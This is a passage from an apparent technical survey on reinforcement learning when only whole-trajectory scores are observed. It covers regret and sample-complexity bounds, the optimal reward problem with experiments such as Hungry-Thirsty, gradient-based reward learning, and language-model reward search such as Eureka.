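Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that sees its states and actions and the sum of its rewards, but not the individual rewards. REINFORCE can learn from such sums, but the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon H when exploration is difficult. Efroni and colleagues instead use least squares, as in return decomposition, to estimate the hidden reward of every state-action pair, with a small penalty on large estimates.

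They judge an algorithm by its *regret*, the total score it loses while learning:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V\* − V(πₖ)].

Here K is the number of runs, V\* is the expected score of the best policy, and V(πₖ) is the expected score of the policy used in run k. Suppose the best policy for the delivery robot averages 18 parcels per shift. If the robot's policies average 12 for ten shifts and 17 for the next ten, its regret is 10 × 6 + 10 × 1 = 70 parcels. When regret grows in proportion to √K, the average regret per run shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

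To keep regret low, the agent has to try runs whose scores it cannot yet predict. The paper's first algorithm therefore adds a bonus to each policy's estimated score, and the bonus is larger for policies that past runs give less information about. Suppose each of 100 past runs contained steps a and b once, so regression on their scores cannot separate the two steps' rewards. The paper's formula then makes the bonus for doing a twice about ten times the bonus for doing a and b again, which encourages the agent to try the run that would separate them.

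Finding the policy with the highest sum of estimate and bonus is computationally hard in general. A second algorithm instead adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where they are uncertain, and solves an ordinary Markov decision process. The table gives the regret bounds for S states and A actions. The last column compares them with the best possible bound for per-step rewards in a problem with 25 states, four actions and 20 steps.

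| Feedback | Transition probabilities | Method | Regret | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Unknown | Best possible | H√(SAK) | 1 |
| Whole run | Known | Bonus | SAH√K | 10 |
| Whole run | Known | Noise | (SA)^1.5 · H√K | 100 |
| Whole run | Unknown | Noise | S² · A^1.5 · H^1.5 · √K | about 2,200 |

An algorithm with ten times the regret needs 100 times as many runs to reach the same average loss. However, the last three rows are upper limits for particular algorithms, and Efroni and colleagues leave open how much a better algorithm could reduce them.

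### Exploring when there are too many states to list

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for images or text. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a set of candidate rewards and a set of candidate value functions, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent. They prove that a learner can get within ε of the best policy's score using about

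C_cov · H³/ε²

runs, multiplied by a measure of how varied the candidates are. This is only about a factor of H more than the bound for a comparable algorithm that sees every reward.

The *coverability* C_cov measures how differently the available policies can behave. For the mixture of data that best covers all the policies, C_cov is the largest factor by which any policy visits some state-action pair more often than the mixture does. It is small if all policies pass through the same few states, and it never exceeds SA, because a mixture spread evenly over all SA state-action pairs keeps the factor within that limit.

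In each round, the algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together. It looks for a pair that fits the scores of past runs, is internally consistent, and predicts a high score from the starting state. It then does one run for each h from 1 to H, following the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Varying the switching point provides information about parts of a run even though only whole runs are scored.

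When each action has only one possible next state, a simpler algorithm needs no separate reward function. The reward for a step is then the value of the action minus the value of the next state, so the value function is enough to compute a score for every trajectory.

### A two-step problem with exponential cost

Coverability can be enormous, and whole-run scores can then be far less useful than step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which the agent chooses a direction in d-dimensional space from a long list. One direction on the list is the target. The similarity between a choice and the target is 1 if they match and at most 1 − ε otherwise. The two rewards are

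- first step: (1 + similarity)/3, plus ε/3 for the target itself;
- second step: (1 − similarity)/3.

An agent that sees both rewards learns from each attempt how close its chosen direction was to the target, and about d²/ε² runs are enough. If it sees only their sum, the similarities cancel. Every wrong direction then has an expected score of 2/3 and the target has 2/3 + ε/3, so trying a wrong direction doesn't help the agent choose the next one. It can only try the candidate directions one by one, and their possible number grows exponentially with d. With d = 100 and ε = 1/3, there can be more than 600 million.

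This is consistent with the earlier bound because each direction leads to its own state, so C_cov is as large as the number of directions in the list. Algorithms with access to both rewards need less data because they use the simple relationship between similarity and reward.

### How a separately fitted reward gets stuck

Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the reward and value function jointly because a learner that first fits the reward and then uses it to explore may never find the best policy. They prove this with an example that has two steps and two candidate rewards, where only the action at the second step matters.

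| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action 1 is better, with a total of 0.40 against 0.39. The learner refits its reward after every run and explores optimistically, following the most promising value function that is still plausible. It gets stuck as follows:

1. The most promising value function at the start predicts a total of 0.59 and favours action 2. The agent takes action 2 and scores 0.39.
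2. Both candidate rewards predict 0.39 exactly, so the regression cannot tell them apart. Suppose it picks the wrong one.
3. The wrong reward labels the two steps 0 and 0.39. The value functions that favour action 1 fit these labels no better than the one that predicted 0.59, so the agent has no reason to switch to them.
4. The agent takes action 2 again and scores 0.39, and the tie remains. It may eventually reject the prediction of 0.59, but the value function that matches the wrong reward also favours action 2.

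One run with action 1 would expose the error, because it would score 0.40 where the wrong reward predicts 0.38. The agent never makes that run, so it keeps losing 0.01 each time, however much data it collects. The loss is small, and the example depends on the regression always breaking ties in favour of the wrong reward and on the agent never acting at random.

Selecting the reward and value function jointly avoids this problem. The true reward and its value function predict 0.40, while the wrong reward and its value function predict 0.39. Both pairs fit the data, so the optimistic learner picks the first, which has the higher prediction, and tries action 1. If the other reward had been the true one, that run would have scored 0.38, which would also have shown which reward was true.

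The learner that fails also alternates between fitting the reward and choosing a policy, so alternating is not enough to prevent the same failure in LR4GPM. Random actions make that failure less likely, but they do not guarantee that LR4GPM avoids it.

### When fitting the reward first is safe

The missing ingredient in that example is a run with action 1. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that fitting the reward first does work on a fixed dataset with good coverage. Their method fits a reward to half of the runs, uses it to label the steps in the other half, and passes those to any algorithm that learns from recorded step rewards. With n runs, the error in a policy's estimated score is at most about

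H^1.5 · √(C_sa/n),

multiplied by a factor for the number of candidate rewards. C_sa is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair at some step and how often the data do.

This ratio, C_sa, concerns single steps. Suppose each run in the data has 20 steps, and a coin toss chooses between two actions at each step. A policy that always picks the first action takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C_sa is 2. But only about one run in a million has the first action at all 20 steps, so the ratio for whole trajectories is about a million. Earlier analyses often depended on the whole-trajectory ratio, which grows exponentially with the horizon.

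It is surprising that the first ratio is enough, because the regression fits only each run's total reward. A fitted reward could be 5 too high in the first half of every run and 5 too low in the second, and still match every total. But suppose many openings lead to the same middle state, and the data combine them with many endings. What happens after that state does not depend on how the agent got there. If the errors cancel in every combination, all the openings must have the same error, and all the endings the opposite one. The errors then also cancel when a new policy joins an opening and an ending from the data. The remaining error is a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

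This simple method needs data that cover every policy the algorithm might output. Another version fits a separate reward for each policy and uses pessimistic estimates, so the data only have to cover the best policy.

### The price of a single score

Ren and Xie also use pessimism to find the exact dependence on the horizon. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot test an optimistic estimate by acting on it. Their algorithm, OPAC, therefore looks for a reward and value function that fit the data but rate the current policy poorly compared with the policy that collected the data. It then improves the policy against that estimate and repeats. About H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are enough, where C_sa is defined for the best policy, and some problems with a C_sa of at most 2 require about H⁴/ε². The known lower bound with per-step rewards is H³/ε², so they conclude that having only one score per trajectory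 adds a factor of H.

The lower bound comes from a problem with a chain of H steps. Each step offers two actions, one of which is better by a small amount Δ. The score for a trajectory is randomly either 0 or H, with an average equal to the true return. Choosing the better action at one step raises the average score by Δ, but the noise is about as large as H, so detecting the difference takes about (H/Δ)² trajectories. Choosing the worse action at every step lowers the expected return by about HΔ. To get within ε of the best policy, the learner has to detect differences of about ε/H, and substituting this for Δ gives about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

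Much of this data is needed because the scores are noisy. If the scores in the chain were exact, H + 1 suitably varied runs would be enough to solve for the gap between the two actions at every step. Many performance metrics, such as a count of parcels delivered on time, are exact once the trajectory is known, so the bound may overstate how much data they require.

The H⁴ in this result cannot be compared directly with the H³ in Chen and colleagues' result. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so a return can reach H, whereas Chen and colleagues scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1. In a 20-step task, a shortfall of 1 on the first scale is 0.05 on the second. Dividing Ren and Xie's returns by H turns their H⁴/ε² into H²/ε². The problems also differ because only Chen and colleagues' learner can choose which runs to make.

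### When every step has to succeed

Exact scores do not help if a run counts only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie's example works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The data consist of random combinations, and the score is 1 for the right one and 0 for the others. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to 2^H, which is about a million for 20 steps. A learner needs at least 262,000 just to bring the expected loss below 1/8. With per-step rewards, a single run would reveal the whole combination, because each reward would show whether that digit was right.

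The runs cover individual steps very well, since half of them contain any given correct digit. Letting the learner choose its own runs would help little, because each run still tests only one combination. A good starting policy helps much more. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, about 12% of 20-step runs succeed, which helps explain why training a capable language model on pass-or-fail scores can work.

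Ren and Xie identify learnable cases with two coefficients. The first, κ, measures how much information about the steps is lost in the final score. For two candidate rewards, it is

(squared difference between their step rewards, summed over the run) / (squared difference between the scores they predict),

with both quantities averaged over the data. κ is the largest value for any pair. For two 20-digit locks that differ in one digit, the numerator is 1, but the scores differ in only one run in 524,288, so κ is at least 524,288.

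The second coefficient, χ, measures how much information is lost when the learner plans backwards from the end of a run. At each step, the learner combines the reward for that step with the predicted score for the rest of the run. If it adds them, a difference between two rewards is unchanged and χ is 1. If it multiplies them and the rest of the run has a 1% chance of success, the difference shrinks to a hundredth. χ uses squares, so the ratio for that step alone would be 10,000.

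The number of trajectories required for the guarantee grows in proportion to κ and χ, so learning is feasible if both stay moderate as the horizon grows. The learner must also know the rule for combining steps, and that rule must be linear in the score for the rest of the run. Sums and products meet this condition, but a minimum, such as the speed of the slowest link in a network route, does not.

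κ does not need to be small when a trajectory's score is the ordinary sum of its rewards. Reward functions that differ only by shaping can make κ infinite, but the learner can find a good policy without identifying which of them is true.

### Restarting a run from the middle

A designer who can restart the environment from any step can estimate the Q-values of a fixed policy μ by using μ to finish the run several times from that step and averaging the final scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that using the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards does not change which policy is best, but using its Q-values may.

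Suppose action A leads to a state with two options, worth 0.2 and 1.0, and action B leads to a state where both options are worth 0.9. The best plan is A followed by the option worth 1.0. If μ picks uniformly at random, the Q-values of A and B are 0.6 and 0.9. Adding up Q-values gives 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 for the best plan and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for B, so the agent would choose B. An advantage is a Q-value minus μ's average score from that state, which is 0.75 at the start, 0.6 after A and 0.9 after B. The advantages add up to −0.15 + 0.4 = 0.25 for the best plan and 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 for B. Each total is the plan's true score minus 0.75, so adding up advantages ranks the plans correctly.

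### Assumptions that practical methods break

The guarantees for learned rewards depend mainly on the assumption that the candidates include the true reward or something very close to it. Nobody can check this for a neural network without knowing the true reward, and if the metric is not a sum over steps, such a reward may not exist. Chen and colleagues allow for an approximation error, but their bound multiplies it by about C_cov · H², where C_cov is the coverability and H is the horizon. With a coverability of 10 and a horizon of 20, the multiplier is 4,000. An error of 0.001 then adds about 4 to the bound, which makes the guarantee meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

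Chen and colleagues' main algorithm and OPAC search exactly over all pairs of rewards and value functions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is computationally inefficient. Practical methods instead adjust neural networks by gradient descent, which may settle on a poor pair. The results for fixed datasets also assume independent runs from one policy, whereas LR4GPM fits its reward to runs from many successive policies and discards the lowest-scoring sets.

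Coverage is a particular problem for language models. If each token is an action, the state is all the text so far, so two answers that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that covering every state is then as hard as covering every trajectory, because the final state contains the entire trajectory. So the argument about recombining openings and endings no longer helps.

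All of these theorems also define a policy's quality as the average of its trajectory scores. They do not cover metrics that are nonlinear across trajectories, such as the driving competition's metric, which multiplies a completion rate by an average time. Qian and colleagues designed LR4GPM for such metrics, so it has no comparable guarantee on them.

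## Choosing the reward that makes the learner score highest

The optimal reward problem is to choose, from a set of candidate rewards, the one that makes a learner score highest after training on it. None of the candidates is assumed to be the true reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) developed this approach as a model of evolution. Natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal has, but animals learn from more immediate signals, such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

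Their definition starts with a learner, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution over environments, and a *fitness function* F that scores everything the learner does in its lifetime. The *optimal reward* is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

r\* = argmax_r E[F(h_r)],

where h_r is the history of a learner that starts untrained in a randomly chosen environment and learns from r. For a designer with a performance metric J, this becomes a problem with two levels:

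- Inner level: π_r = Learn(r), the policy the learner reaches by training on r.
- Outer level: r\* = argmax_r J(π_r).

The two versions differ slightly, because fitness includes the learner's mistakes along the way and J(π_r) counts only the finished policy.

Neither version compares the reward with the metric. Suppose the returns under reward A exactly match the delivery robot's parcel counts, but a robot trained on A delivers only 12 parcels per shift. The returns under reward B have little to do with the counts, but a robot trained on B delivers 16. Return decomposition would choose A because A has zero prediction error, but B is the better solution to the two-level problem because it leads to more deliveries.

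The metric can take any form, since the outer level uses only a score for each trained policy. If the candidates include a reward that translates the metric directly, the optimal reward by definition performs at least as well as that one. In practice, this holds only if the search finds the best candidate.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Each environment has food in one corner and water in another, and they stay there for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each later step. It cannot eat while it is thirsty.

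The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and drinking earns no fitness. It learns by *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent observes its position, hunger and thirst, but the candidate rewards depend only on hunger and thirst, so each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. They tested each candidate with the learning rate and exploration rate that worked best for it on a coarse grid, because using the same settings for all of them could have favored some rewards over others.

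The best candidate was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Its two values differ by 0.04, which is the penalty per step for being thirsty. Every reward that outperformed the best reward based on fitness alone penalized thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Agents trained on the best reward learned to go back and forth between the food and the water.

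A reward given only for eating would eventually teach the agent to drink, because its state includes thirst, but learning would be slow. The food and water are at least five moves apart, so even an agent that walks straight to the food after drinking has at most a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it is thirsty again. An untrained agent wanders, so its early drinks almost never lead to a meal. The thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately, before the agent has learned the route to the food.

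Too large a penalty also lowers fitness. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time than the best reward did, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

Negative rewards also helped by encouraging exploration. The agent's initial value estimates were close to zero, so small penalties made untried actions look better than familiar ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards that gave a positive number for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly. The best reward based only on hunger, which could use any two numbers for being hungry and not being hungry, is a fairer comparison because it could also encourage exploration. It still scored lower than the reward with a thirst penalty. Researchers have since used Hungry-Thirsty to test how well experts write rewards by hand.

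In a second experiment, food was inside boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so no behaviour could earn fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions nevertheless penalised opening a box slightly less than doing nothing (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents trained on it practised opening boxes, so they could already do it when the food appeared. Fitting a reward function to scores from the first half could not have produced this preference, because every score was zero.

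### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that these advantages come from the agent's limits. Their argument has four premises:

1. The designer cares about the agent's behaviour, so a reward is useful only for the behaviour it produces.
2. An unlimited agent would find the best possible behaviour from the designer's own reward, so no other reward could improve on it.
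3. Real agents have limits, such as a short planning horizon, an incomplete view of the world or too little time to learn. With the designer's reward, they may fall short of the best behaviour.
4. A different reward changes what a limited agent does, and some of these changes bring its behaviour closer to the best.

The second premise is true by definition, and few people would dispute the first and third. The fourth needs evidence, because an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward might be just as bad at maximising any other reward.

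To test it, Sorg and colleagues varied a single limit. A simulated bird looks for a worm in one of three dead-end corridors, and a new worm appears in another corridor after each meal. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needs to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. The alternative rewards combine this with a bonus of

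1 − 1/c

for taking an action that the bird last took in the same state c steps ago. An action repeated after two steps earns half the full bonus, and one repeated after 100 steps earns 99% of it.

The researchers searched for the best combination separately at each planning depth from zero to nine. At depth zero, the bonus made no difference because the bird acts randomly whatever its reward. At depths eight and nine, the bird was effectively unlimited and gained nothing from the bonus. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal because it made the bird search systematically when no worm was within its planning horizon. At some depths, it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

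Premise 2 already implies the result at depth eight, so it is mainly a check on the experiment. The main evidence for premise 4 is the gains at intermediate depths. However, the researchers designed both the environment and the bonus to suit this limit. Their test on Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line, is more independent evidence. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest.

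The benefit can be large when the agent cannot see everything that matters. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a bird that sees the worm only when it is on the same square and has no memory of the corridors it has just searched. The bird's model predicts food wherever it has found some before, and planning with that model can leave it stuck. Over 10,000 steps, the bird ate an average of 409 worms with the best reward, 61 when it moved at random and only 1 with the reward for eating alone. The best reward weighted the bonus at 0.99 and eating at 0.15.

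A reward that suits an agent's limits can also work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room, where the bird could not tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew it away from the worm. The bird's model was wrong about part of each world. In both, a penalty for visiting places where the model made errors led the bird to take a longer but more reliable route. In the world with the fan, the designer's reward produced 0.034 worms per step, the reward tuned for that world produced 0.081, and the reward tuned for the dark room produced 0.078.

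Potential-based shaping cannot correct limits like these, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The bird without memory needs a lasting reason to keep searching. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for policy gradients. If the final potential is zero, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), whatever the action at step t. They therefore act as a baseline and leave the average REINFORCE update unchanged, though they can reduce or increase its noise depending on how well the potential is chosen.

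### Searching by trial and error

The simplest way to solve the two-level problem is exhaustive search, as in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, but this quickly becomes impractical as rewards become more detailed. If each situation can take ten possible reward values, four situations give 10,000 candidate rewards and ten situations give ten billion.

*Genetic programming* searches over small programs that compute rewards, without listing every candidate. It trains agents on a population of these programs, keeps the programs whose agents score well, and alters and recombines them to produce the next generation. Niekum (2010) applied this method to Hungry-Thirsty in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The reward evolved with hunger and thirst as inputs outperformed the best of the 3,240 candidates, partly because its values did not have to come from a fixed list.

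Niekum then added the agent's coordinates as inputs. This version lagged behind until about the tenth generation and then did slightly better. Adding two or four random numbers as inputs slowed the search only a little, which suggests evolution can pick out the relevant inputs in a small problem. More recent methods search for the same kind of program by asking a language model to write it.

### Gradients through a planning agent

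An algorithm can use a gradient to improve a reward if it can calculate how a small change in the reward affects the agent's behaviour, whereas trial and error only shows which rewards work. Sorg, Singh and Lewis do this in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* for an agent that plans with a model. Since planning turns a reward into a choice of actions, they treat the numbers in the reward function as the parameters of the policy.

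Let Q_d(s, a) be the value that the agent calculates for action a by planning d steps ahead, and η the reward's parameters. The effect of η on this value is

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b),

where T is the agent's model of what happens next and b is the action the plan would take in s′. In other words, raising the reward for a state raises the value of every action that the agent expects to lead there, by an amount that depends on how likely and how distant the state is. The algorithm, PGRD, combines this with an ordinary policy gradient and adjusts the reward to increase the designer's score.

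PGRD improves the reward during a single lifetime, so it does not need a separate run for each candidate reward. In the worm task, it improved the scores of birds with short planning horizons. It did not help birds that could plan six steps ahead, because that was far enough in this version of the task. When the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, but with a separately adjustable reward for every observation and action, the bird still reached the best possible score.

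### One gradient step through a learning agent

PGRD's agent plans from scratch at every step, so the reward affects its behaviour directly. In an agent that learns a policy, the reward affects behaviour through the policy update. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) calculates this effect with the chain rule. Its algorithm, LIRPG, adds a learned reward r̂ to the task's own reward r. It trains the policy on the sum and adjusts r̂ only to increase the total of r.

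Write gₜ for ∇_θ log π(aₜ|sₜ), the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. After one run, the policy's parameters become

θ′ = θ + α Σₜ gₜ Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t}[rᵢ + λr̂ᵢ],

where α is the step size and λ the weight on the learned reward. Only the r̂ᵢ depend on the reward's parameters η. Differentiating J(θ′) and collecting the terms for each step gives

∇_η J(θ′) = αλ Σᵢ cᵢ ∇_η r̂ᵢ, where cᵢ = Σ_{t≤i} γ^{i−t} gₜ · ∇J(θ′).

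The product gₜ · ∇J(θ′) is positive if making action aₜ more likely would raise the score. The reward for step i reinforces the actions up to and including that step, so the algorithm raises that reward if those actions are helpful on balance and lowers it if they are harmful.

A choice between two actions makes the calculation concrete. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the actions score m₁ and m₂ on the metric, and the policy trains only on the learned reward, with λ = 1. On average, one update gives

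θ′ = θ + αp(1 − p)(r̂₁ − r̂₂).

If p′ is the new probability of action 1, the gradient for its reward is

∂J/∂r̂₁ = αp(1 − p) · p′(1 − p′) · (m₁ − m₂),

and the gradient for r̂₂ is the negative of this. Let p = 0.5, α = 1, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, with both learned rewards at zero. The first policy update changes nothing, so p′ is also 0.5 and the gradients are 0.0625 and −0.0625. With a step size of 8, the learned rewards become 0.5 and −0.5. The next policy update raises θ from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of action 1 from 50% to 56%.

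The method learns slowly when the agent rarely picks the better action. By the same formula, if the agent initially picks action 1 only 1% of the time, the gradient is more than 600 times smaller. The algorithm also estimates gradients from actual runs, so it learns nothing about the better action until the agent tries it. Devidze notes that LIRPG struggles when rewards are extremely sparse because it needs some non-zero rewards to update r̂.

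Estimating ∇J(θ′) would normally require a second run with the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by reusing the first run and weighting each action by how much more likely the updated policy is to choose it. Their agents outperformed standard actor-critic agents on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine. But for each game they tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings and reported the best. The standard agents kept their default settings, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

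Their tests in MuJoCo are more convincing because they did not tune the settings for each task. When the task's reward arrived only every 20 steps, LIRPG improved PPO's results in four of five tasks and worsened them in the fifth, a four-legged walker. Training the policy on the learned reward alone worked about as well as training it on the sum of the learned and task rewards in three tasks, better in one and worse in one, so the learned reward contained most of what the policy needed.

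### Looking beyond the next update

LIRPG considers only the next policy update, so it may undervalue a reward that pays off after many updates. Gupta and colleagues ask how the reward affects the policy at the end of training. Let Δ(θ, η) be the learner's average update. Training has converged when Δ = 0. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy's parameters must shift to make Δ zero again, which gives

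dθ/dη = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂η.

Multiplying this by the gradient of J shows how to change the reward. The calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every policy parameter. With a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries, so a practical algorithm has to approximate the inverse.

Gupta and colleagues' method starts from a primary reward that defines the task and an auxiliary reward that contains the designer's hints. It learns how much weight to give each and what correction to add. If the hints mislead the agent, the method can reduce the auxiliary reward's weight to zero. In tests ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control, they found that the method produced good policies even when the hints were misleading.

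Many rewards may lead to equally good policies, including a reward that ignores every hint. The method therefore also learns the discount factor and subtracts a penalty proportional to it from the score. The penalty favours rewards that promptly show which actions are good, so that even a short-sighted learner can use them.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a learned reward can help when the designer's reward is right and only the learning algorithm is flawed. Common policy gradient methods discount the rewards that follow each action but leave out a further factor of γᵗ that should give later actions less weight, so their updates are not the true gradient of the discounted return. A suitable reward and discount factor can make the flawed update equal the correct one.

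Both LIRPG and this method define the score as the expected return from a known reward. A designer who can only score whole trajectories can treat the score as a reward on the last step. If the metric is nonlinear across trajectories, the outer level would also need the changing weights from the chain rule.

### Rewards that follow the learner's progress

The best reward early in training may not be the best one later. In Devidze's approach, a teacher chooses a reward before each round of training. It picks the one that should be most informative for the learner's current policy, subject to constraints such as being easy for a person to interpret. In a navigation task and a key-fetching task, the method produced separate rewards for learners with different initial policies and revised them as training progressed.

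This teacher already knows a good policy, but a designer with only a metric does not. Another of Devidze's methods, ExploRS, needs no teacher. The agent learns its own reward as it trains and receives a bonus for exploring, which addresses LIRPG's difficulty with very sparse rewards. The method in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* also needs no teacher, because it learns from the success of the policies it trains.

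### The cost of testing rewards on a learner

Trying each of the 3,240 Hungry-Thirsty rewards for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, and the researchers repeated this for many environments and learning settings. This is feasible in a small grid, but if each candidate required an hour of training, one run of each would take 135 days on a single machine. Choosing between candidates during training, as *ORSO* does, takes less computation but may reject a reward whose benefits appear late.

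The highest score among thousands of candidate rewards may also be partly due to luck. Sorg and colleagues guarded against this in the worm task by choosing rewards on runs of 10,000 steps and then testing the chosen rewards over 200 new runs of 200,000 steps. These tests add to the computation required.

Gradient methods avoid a full training run for every candidate reward. However, PGRD typically finds only a local optimum, LIRPG works only with policy gradient learners, and Gupta and colleagues' method assumes that the learner converges.

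Even a successful search finds the best reward only for the learner used in the search. An engineer who gives the bird a longer planning horizon has to search again, because a bonus that helped it find worms may now distract it from worms it can already see. Changing the learning rate or the length of training can also change which reward is best. A reward that accurately divides the metric among the steps remains accurate when the learner changes, although the new learner may have more trouble learning from it.

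## Searching for reward programs with language models

A language model can search for reward programs in a better-informed way than genetic programming, because it can read a description of the task, write a plausible reward at the first attempt and revise it after seeing how training went. Most methods repeat four steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
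2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
3. The performance metric ranks the policies.
4. The language model receives the best reward, with information about how training went, and writes improved versions.

The search selects rewards by the scores of the policies trained on them, so it is the two-level optimal reward problem with a language model proposing the candidates.

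### One round of Eureka

In *Eureka*, the best-known version, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of each task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the states and actions, but no existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs per round. Some had bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records one Eureka round with eight candidate reward programs for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight ran, and the PPO algorithm trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policy trained on reward A pressed the button in 89% of attempts, while the one trained on reward H never did. Eureka kept A and discarded the rest. It then showed the language model how the values of each term in A, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training,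 and the model wrote a revised version.

Ma and colleagues call this feedback *reward reflection*. It helps because a success rate alone does not show what went wrong. If the reaching term rose during training and the pressing term stayed near zero, for example, the arm was learning to approach the button without pushing it. The model can respond by changing a number or a formula, or by adding a term. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, GPT-4 did all three. It made the reward for matching the target angle more sensitive, replaced a raw distance with a capped exponential and added a term for how fast the object spins.

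### Eureka's original results

In 2023, Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks with rewards written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates. They reported that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%).

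The result is more credible because others had tuned the PPO settings for the human rewards, and because each final reward had to succeed in five new training runs. The correlation between the winning rewards and the human ones was mostly weak, and it was weaker on harder tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested two parts of the method separately. Removing reward reflection lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than a single round of 32, which suggested that feedback helped more than extra attempts.

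### Keeping more of the search history

Eureka builds each round on one reward program, so it can lose a good idea that first appeared in a badly tuned program. Several methods from 2026 keep more of the search history.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the rewards in a tree, where each new reward is a child of the one it revises. To choose which branch to extend, the search gives each child the score

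Q + λ[√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v].

Q is the normalised value of the rewards on that branch, N counts visits, and v reflects the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. If the parent has 20 visits, the square root is 2.47 for a child with one visit and 0.78 for a child with ten, so the search also tries branches it has visited less. The weight λ shrinks over time. The language model extends a branch in one of five ways, such as adjusting weights, borrowing terms from other successful rewards or trying something deliberately different.

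In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the search keeps a collection of reward terms, called modules, instead of whole programs. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with the metric during training. If no reward in a round comes close to the best so far, the search returns to the previous collection.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious adjustments to the best one, and the Evolver combines good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards so far, and later rounds use the Explorer less.

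Each paper reports that its own method beat Eureka on average, but Eureka's scores vary greatly between papers. Higher is better on all three of these tasks:

| Eureka as run by | Language model | Ant | Shadow Hand | Franka Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5.77 | 12.27 | 0.52 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 6.59 | 4.93 | 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.35 | 17.11 | 0.40 |

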